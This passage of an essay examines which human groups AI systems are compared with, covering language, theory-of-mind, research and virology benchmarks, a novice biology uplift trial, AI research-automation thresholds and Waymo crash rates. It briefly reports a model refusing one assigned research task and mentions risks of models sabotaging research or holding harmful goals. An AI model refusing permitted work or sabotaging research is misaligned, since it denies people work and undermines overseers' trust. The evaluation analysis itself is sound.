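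The models were almost perfect when the inner noun was right next to its verb ("the man holds"). With three words between them, the models did worse than chance when the inner noun was singular and the other two nouns were plural. People had done better than chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment, so Lakretz and colleagues called the models' handling of syntax "brittle" compared with humans'.

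However, the people had received far more help. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that the people did 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence and learned after each one whether they had been right. The models got no instructions or examples, which Lampinen likens to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Language models learn from all kinds of internet text, including jokes and hurried forum comments, so a bare sentence doesn't indicate that careful grammar is wanted.

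Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a larger model than those in the original study, with and without a few correct sentences in front of each question. With no examples, Chinchilla did worse than chance on two difficult types of sentence. With two short examples, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", it made fewer errors than people on every type. With eight, its error rate was below 10% on every type. It still did much better than people on the hardest type when the eight examples had no nesting, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect.

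Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. On their first try after the practice trials, people were not clearly better than chance on the hardest sentences. They may have improved later, but only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw the hardest type five times, which is too little data to tell.

The people still read Italian and could report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to choose the verb immediately. Lampinen's results remove most of the evidence that models handle nesting worse than people, but because of these differences they don't establish that models handle it better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects such cases to the linguists' distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows up on one occasion under particular constraints.

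Examples can also help too much. Hardt (2025) found in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that five examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 19.5% to 84.5% on sentences with four nested clauses. But these examples had the same structure as the test sentences and came with answers, so GPT-4 could have picked up a shortcut from them. Five examples lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 45.5% to 9.5%.

### When the conditions favour the models

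Newer models do far better on nested sentences, but some of the newer comparisons are unfair to people. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and models on sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People answered 32.3% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 and o3 both got 98%. But the people saw one word at a time, at half a second per word including the pause, and then had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once, along with four worked examples, whereas the people had only two practice items.

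Those conditions suit a study of how people understand sentences as they read, but not a claim that models know grammar better than people do, because a person with a pencil and a few minutes could presumably work out most of the answers.

On another type of sentence, people did much worse than guessing. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people wrongly think that the man hunted the deer. People got 13% of yes-or-no questions about such sentences right, while GPT-5 got 32% with little reasoning and 87% with more. GPT-5 easily passes as "human-level" if that means being as accurate as people, but 87% is too high if it means understanding sentences the way people do.

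Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, found that models often relied on what is plausible rather than on grammar. They paired ordinary sentences with odd ones of the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Without step-by-step reasoning, three models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six, and their accuracy on the odd sentences fell further behind their accuracy on the ordinary ones. Reasoning helped a lot, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 15.6% to 60.8% on the hardest questions about odd sentences with six nested clauses. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models.

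The human comparison in that study was only a pilot with 24 volunteers. Three people answered six questions about each sentence, so each human score comes from 18 answers. On ordinary sentences, people scored 39% (7 of 18) with three nested clauses and 72% (13 of 18) with four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies, but there was only one sentence at each level, so the four-clause sentence may have been easier.

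### Understanding what others believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. Ackerman (2026) tested it in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* with a text game in which characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. The player must decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask for information or do nothing. People and models received the same information. When models had to answer without reasoning first, those from before mid-2025 did no better than chance, while the newest matched people at tracking what others knew. Even the newest could not tell when they were missing information themselves unless they reasoned first.

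The ten human players came from Slack channels about AI alignment. Ackerman suspects that they were brighter and more attentive than most people, and uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable. He argues that the selection matters little, since theory of mind is universal. This argument is only partly convincing, because the game also requires patience with long instructions, and ordinary adults might score lower for that reason alone.

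Changing the prompt can raise a model's performance from well below people's to about the same level. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 67 people and several models played an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, against an employer who decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, far fewer than the people. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 27.8, not significantly different from the people's result. GPT-5 matched people without being asked to predict. It also adapted better than people to different opponents at rock-paper-scissors, though the people had only three seconds per move.

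*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches conditions for people and models more systematically. It converts 258 published psychology experiments using software that generates the human task and the model's prompt from one specification. Many of the questions, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no right answer, so *CogGym* measures how closely a model's average answers follow people's, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. The best model reached 0.59 on text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample.

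A new group of people is a fairer comparison than half of the original group, because any two samples differ a little. For 15 of the experiments, Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the model's answers were less like the original participants' than the new participants' were, even under closely matched conditions. But on the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, the model's 73% accuracy was not significantly different from people's 79%.

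Equal scores can also come from different processes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of models that passed false-belief tests. The models relied partly on components that detect when any representation, such as an outdated photograph, doesn't match the world, though they may also have some machinery specific to beliefs. A matched test can therefore show that a model is as accurate as people on false-belief stories, but not that it has the same ability.

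### Designing experiments

Ordinary adults are not a useful comparison for AI in research, even when both work under closely matched conditions. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, instead used 24 specialists, who had 4 to 16 paid hours to prepare. On each of its eight AI research tasks, a person or a model described experiments, and an AI coder ran them and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

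The main measure is how much computing the model and the human baseline need to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result, the model would need about 17. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of them. The next-best Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not be faster than the experts.

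The experts' score uses the best attempt on each task, which an average of three people tried, so a typical expert would be further behind Opus 5.5. The model also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay of $119 an hour. But researchers who normally write their own code may have done worse because they had to work through the coder. Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well with and without the coder, but that doesn't show how the people would have done alone.

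An AI judge classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature, and it found none among the experts' submissions either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. The tasks therefore give no evidence about whether models or experts are more original, perhaps because 40 hours of computing on an assigned problem rarely calls for a new invention.

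The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal's tasks also come with a clear score and quick feedback, unlike most research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version and would presumably have done worse on it too, so 0.54 understates how well the model compares with them. Lampinen found a similar mismatch, where the people were also the ones who got help. TasteVal also assigns the problems, so it can't show whether a model would choose good ones.

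### Predicting what an experiment will find

Researchers often have to guess how experiments will turn out, because they can't run them all. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well human experts and AI models can do this, using 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. It matched experts to questions by subfield. Its 33 subfields are much closer to a working researcher's speciality than GPQA's three broad subjects. Three quarters of the experts had doctorates. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could not search the web, because they might have found the published results.

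The experts got about 20% right and the models between 14% and 26%, so by accuracy alone the models were about level with the experts and the best ones were slightly ahead. These scores are low. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options and make up 40% of the test, would give a score of 10% to 13% even if every other answer were wrong.

But the experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Both rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

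The averages limit how often the experts can have been so reliable. If they were right at least 5% of the time at every rating, and a share s of the questions got the top one, then

0.80s + 0.05(1 − s) ≤ 0.20

so s is at most one fifth. A laboratory that relied on the experts' top-rated predictions would still have to run most of its experiments, but it could skip some with reasonable confidence. It could not do this with the models' predictions, even though the best models were right more often overall. The models did do better on questions that the experts rated as predictable, so a laboratory might get the most from a model by having an expert decide when to trust it.

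Newer models may be more accurate or better at judging their own predictions. Any new comparison should report both, because a model could score well above the experts' 20% accuracy and still be less useful than the experts for deciding which experiments to skip.

### Solved open problems

On an open problem, AI is compared with everyone who has tried to solve it. No sample of people can provide a baseline, because nobody has solved the problem.

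In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about formulas, built from sums and products, that move every point in space to a new position. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, similar formulas can move every point back. The counterexample sends two different points to the same place, so no formula can move both back. Anyone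 can check it by calculating the determinant and working out where the two points go. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results are very strong evidence about peak ability. The comparison already includes every mathematician who worked on the problem, whereas a benchmark's "best human" may be beaten when researchers test more people. The systems also can't have copied the answers, since none existed. One verified solution is enough to show that AI can sometimes do what the best people have failed to do. The Jacobian result supports a slightly weaker claim, because the person using the model may have helped find the counterexample.

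How far a solution surpasses human ability depends on how hard people had tried to find one. Both results are disproofs, and mathematicians who expect a conjecture to be true presumably spend most of their time trying to prove it. A counterexample may go unfound for decades partly because few people look for one.

A solved problem says much less about how often a system succeeds. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer tries it on 300 of them. The chance that it solves at least one is

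1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

The developer will almost certainly be able to announce a breakthrough, even though the system fails on about 297 of the problems. Estimating its success rate would require knowing every problem it attempted.

Most research is also quite unlike either problem. Erdős had already stated the question precisely, and other mathematicians could check the answer. Working researchers spend much of their time deciding what to ask, and in many fields they must judge whether a messy result means anything. Months after both breakthroughs, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. To compare a system with a typical mathematician, researchers could give both the same set of modest unsolved questions, chosen in advance, and count the failures as well as the successes.

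## Whom should claims about risk use?

Claims about risk should compare an AI system with different people depending on how the harm would happen. For misuse, the useful comparison is between what a malicious person can do with the system and without it. For AI that speeds up AI research, the system should be compared with the researchers whose work it would take over. For accidents, it should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the task, such as human drivers.

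### The people named in safety frameworks

The big AI developers publish safety frameworks that say which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. Their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly describe the people a model might help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce weapons of known kinds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to help for "novice" actors and defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Most adults have no such background, so a study of average adults would not test either threshold.

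Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers instead to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes people's means but not their knowledge. A virologist with little money could fit this description without being a novice.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for models that help people who are already skilled. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use it in place of one of a few hundred "world-leading specialists". It reaches OpenAI's if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work without a person. A trial with students can't show whether a model has reached either threshold.

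The frameworks also specify what people would have had without the model. OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If each of five releases made a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply the novice's chance of success by about 2.5 (1.2⁵).

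OpenAI's wording may change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Beating virologists on a test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why a procedure failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. There are 279, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2025, gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them search the web. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

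These scores look low for experts because the marking is strict. People and models have to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each list has five statements and the judgements are independent. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who judges 85% correctly would get 44%. So o3 scored about twice as high as the experts, but it may have been only about 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

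Changing the answer format can also make the gap look larger. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The virologists took the harder version, so comparing their 22% with o3's 59% would give a gap of 37 points, when the gap on the same version was 22 points.

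The virologists are a good comparison for the claim that a model can give advice as well as an expert can. But the comparison does not show how much the advice would help a novice. A model could beat every virologist on the test and still be of little use to someone who can't ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or do the work by hand.

A model can also score below human experts and still increase the danger from novices. Suppose a novice can solve 5% of the problems in some procedure, an expert 60% and a model 40%. A novice who could follow the model's advice would then solve nearly 40%, almost eight times as many as before. Reed and colleagues suggest that scoring below human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but such a score is weak grounds for ruling out danger from novices.

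### Helping novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

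The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions from the researchers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models, including o3, came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and lacked the usual filters for dangerous requests.

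| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The last comparison in the table was statistically significant, while the one for all participants narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and they were ahead of the others at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

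The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were only nine successes in total, too few to detect even a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant result. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

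Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with the models' test scores. One is that novices, unlike experts, don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The other is that participants may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded an image, for example, although people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

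The participants match the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks fairly well. Most were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields. The 18% from the humanities and other subjects fit less well, since they may have lacked even a basic technical background.

The trial differs from a real case of misuse in several ways. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made them easier for both groups. But Anthropic's threshold also covers groups, and these participants could not work together. Suppose five people each have a 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks on their own. The chance that at least one does so is

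1 − (1 − 0.066)⁵ = 0.29

This assumes that their chances are independent. People who share what they learn could do even better, with or without AI. All the models in the trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that models that outscored virologists did not give novices a large advantage in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about how much a current model could help the same people.

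### Reporting who took the test

Some of these problems would be easier to spot if developers followed STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues. Under STREAM, developers disclose basic facts about the human sample, any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took, and anything in the recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking every expert from the same research group. Developers should put this information in the model's report, even if another organisation tested the people.

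A developer without a human baseline should explain why and provide another comparison. For example, it could ask a panel of experts beforehand what score would worry them. If its model is not among the most capable, it could compare the model with a leading one that scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on comparisons with leading models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because those models keep getting more capable.

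Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the standard. Google had compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the virology test, as they acknowledge, they had to compare Gemini's score on the easier version with the experts' score on the harder one, so the comparison favors Gemini. None of the three developers said what result would have shown their conclusions about risk to be wrong.

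The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes some of the details that McCaslin and colleagues want. It reports that the model answered only the text questions in the virology test, and that the experts scored 21.1% on those questions. It also states that the experts answered only some of the questions on a second test, about dangerous pathogens.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the current standard for benchmarks, but offer only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Benchmarks and trials need separate rules because a poor sample biases them in opposite directions. Bored experts score lower on a benchmark, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a trial, few bored novices succeed even with a model that could have helped them, so the model looks safer than it is. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and the average participant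 attended 37 of the 39 sessions, so boredom probably doesn't explain their result.

### Junior, mid-career and top AI researchers

AI that does AI research could make later models arrive faster than people can test or prepare for them. Developers have set thresholds for this risk at several levels of human seniority.

| People | Threshold | What crossing it would warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researchers | Anthropic, 2025: a model can fully automate their work | The company is starting to rely on AI for routine research |
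| Mid-career engineers | OpenAI, "High": equivalent to giving every researcher a very good one as an assistant | Progress may be starting to speed up |
| Top researchers | OpenAI, "Critical": a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | New abilities may arrive faster than the company can oversee them |

How much each level could speed up research depends on how much of the work those people do. Suppose entry-level staff do 30% of the work, mid-career staff 50% and top researchers 20%, and each project needs all three in sequence. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

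1 / (1 − s)

Automating the entry-level work makes research 1.4 times as fast. If AI also does the mid-career work, research becomes five times as fast, and if it does all the work, human labour no longer limits the pace. These are upper limits, because experiments would still take computing time.

Crossing the entry-level threshold is therefore an early warning. It leaves time to improve security and to check whether models could sabotage the research they help with. Once a model reached this threshold, the policy then in force required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than the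 company would like. Part of the problem may be that entry-level researchers improve quickly, so a model could match a new employee in their first week but not the same person a year later.

OpenAI may already have passed a similar level. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the company believed it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, which does not require comparing it with actual interns. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human work. This measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much it achieves. The agents would match one mid-career assistant per researcher only if each agent workday were worth about a third of the assistant's.

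A threshold at the level of top researchers is easier to interpret but gives a much later warning. Anthropic's current policy applies when models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google's applies when a model could fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at roughly the same cost as the people. A model that cost four times as much as the staff would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google's. Google's wording is ambiguous. If "any team" means every team, the threshold is very high, but if one team is enough, a model crosses it once it can automate the team whose work is easiest to automate. The researchers in *TasteVal* were specialists, so a model that matches them on assigned experiments is some way beyond the entry-level threshold but well short of replacing a whole team.

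Developers can also measure the pace of progress, without having to choose a group of people. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to AI. In its example, if computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, because two years of progress would fit into one. OpenAI's threshold is one generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the example above, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace of research, and 80% to make it five times as fast.

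*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive and that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" well enough to measure one. That seems right, and measuring pace also gives a warning only after research has sped up. The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. That is easier to measure, but the result depends on which people METR times. Two working months is about 330 hours. If METR had timed contractors, maintainers who were 5 to 18 times as fast would need only 18 to 66 hours for the same work.

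### Average drivers and careful drivers

Driving differs from the other two risks because the worry is that the system will perform worse than people, not that it will be too capable. The average driver is easy to defend as a standard because a system that crashes less than average makes the roads safer when it replaces average driving. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger who would never get into a car with a drunk driver could reasonably expect a robotaxi to be safer than that average.

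UN and British rules set the higher standard. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It uses a "competent and careful human driver" to decide which crashes a system should have avoided. In one of its models, such a driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the modelled driver would have crashed, the regulators treat the crash as unpreventable.

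Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, so the effect of replacing the people who actually drive matters as well as how the system compares with a good driver.

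Careful drivers are much harder to measure than average ones. Police records show how many crashes happened, but nobody records how many miles people drove carefully. Researchers can't solve this by picking drivers who have never crashed, because some of them have just been lucky. Picking drivers this way guarantees them a perfect past record, much as selecting GPQA's questions partly by its original experts' answers raised those experts' scores.

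### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares its cars with average human driving. Its researchers describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). To calculate the human rate, they count the passenger vehicles involved in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and divide by the miles such vehicles drove there. They limit the comparison to the types of road Waymo's cars use and give more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most. They also raise the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. For both people and Waymo, they count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

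Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

One objection is that the adjustment for unreported crashes inflates the human rate. Waymo's researchers have used a US government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 82% figure rests on the same estimate, removing the adjustment lowers the human rate to 68% of its adjusted value. Waymo's rate is then 0.18 / 0.68, or about 26%, of the human rate instead of 18%, so Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. This comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, because it has to report its crashes to the federal government even when nobody calls the police.

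A more important objection is that the benchmark includes careless drivers. Suppose careless driving makes up a share m of human miles and a share c of human injury crashes. The rate for careful driving, relative to the average, is then

(1 − c) / (1 − m)

The table shows Waymo's advantage over careful drivers if 10% of miles are careless.

| Careless share of injury crashes | Careful drivers' crash rate, relative to average | Waymo's reduction, compared with careful drivers |
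|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 73% |
| 60% | 0.44 | About 60% |

Careful drivers would match Waymo's injury crash rate only if careless driving accounted for about 84% of injury crashes. That seems unlikely, because the benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault and careful people also get hit by others. So Waymo's cars probably have fewer injury crashes than careful drivers do, though by less than 82%.

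Waymo itself has also used simulations to compare its system with a careful driver. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes in Arizona and replaced the driver who had to react with either Waymo's system or a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%, so the system had a third fewer crashes (25% compared with 37.5%). The tested system is several years older than the one now on the road, and fatal crashes aren't typical, so this doesn't replace the larger comparison. But it shows how much smaller the system's advantage can be against a stronger group.

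The benchmark may also be the wrong comparison for Waymo's own passengers. Many would otherwise take a taxi or an Uber, whose drivers may crash more or less often than average. Waymo's cars are newer than most, so some of the difference could come from better brakes and crash-avoidance equipment, which a human driver in a new car would have too.

The figure covers injury crashes, so we can learn little from it about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving 270 million miles would be involved in crashes that killed about three people. With so few expected deaths, a death rate twice or half as high could easily go undetected because of chance.

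It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not raise its injury-crash rate. The same software drives every car, so a fault like this can appear across the fleet at once, whereas one person's bad habit affects only one car. A low average rate is good evidence about ordinary driving, but regulators still need to test unusual situations separately.

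### When a cautious assessor should choose a weaker group

A cautious assessor should choose the comparison group that makes a reassuring conclusion harder to reach. That means a weaker group when judging whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and a stronger one when judging whether a system is safe enough to use. A model will overtake a weaker group sooner, which will raise concern earlier. An assessor who compared a dangerous model only with world-leading specialists would consider it acceptable for too long, as would one who compared a robotaxi only with drunk drivers.

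Trials of uplift need a slightly different rule, because the people in them use the system rather than compete with it. The reassuring conclusion is that the model doesn't help, so a cautious assessor should recruit the members of the relevant group who are most likely to benefit. For the novice thresholds, those might be biology students who use AI every day and can work in teams. If they gain little, most other novices probably would too.

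An AI doesn't always have to outperform highly skilled people to cause harm. The AI in the persuasion experiments beat champion debaters, but a system only as persuasive as an ordinary fraudster could still do a lot of damage if it cost almost nothing to run and could talk to a million people at once.

The main argument against a weak comparison group is that it produces false alarms. Precautions cost money and can keep useful models from doctors and researchers, and after several false alarms a company may start to ignore later ones. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth taking when the probability of that harm exceeds C / H. If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the cost, that threshold is one in 1,000. A weak comparison group therefore makes sense for weapons that could kill thousands of people,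 and for cheap first steps such as closer testing. Halting development is much more expensive, so it needs stronger evidence than a model outperforming entry-level researchers.

Comparing an AI with a strong group can also be a mistake. Suppose that, over the same distance, average drivers have 100 injury crashes, careful drivers 60 and an automated system 70. The system fails the careful-driver standard, but keeping it off the road would cause 30 extra crashes if average drivers took its place. If it replaced careful professional drivers, allowing it would cause 10 extra crashes. So a regulator who wants to prevent injuries also needs to know who would otherwise be driving. Even a system worse than a careful driver could be much safer for someone who would otherwise drive home drunk.
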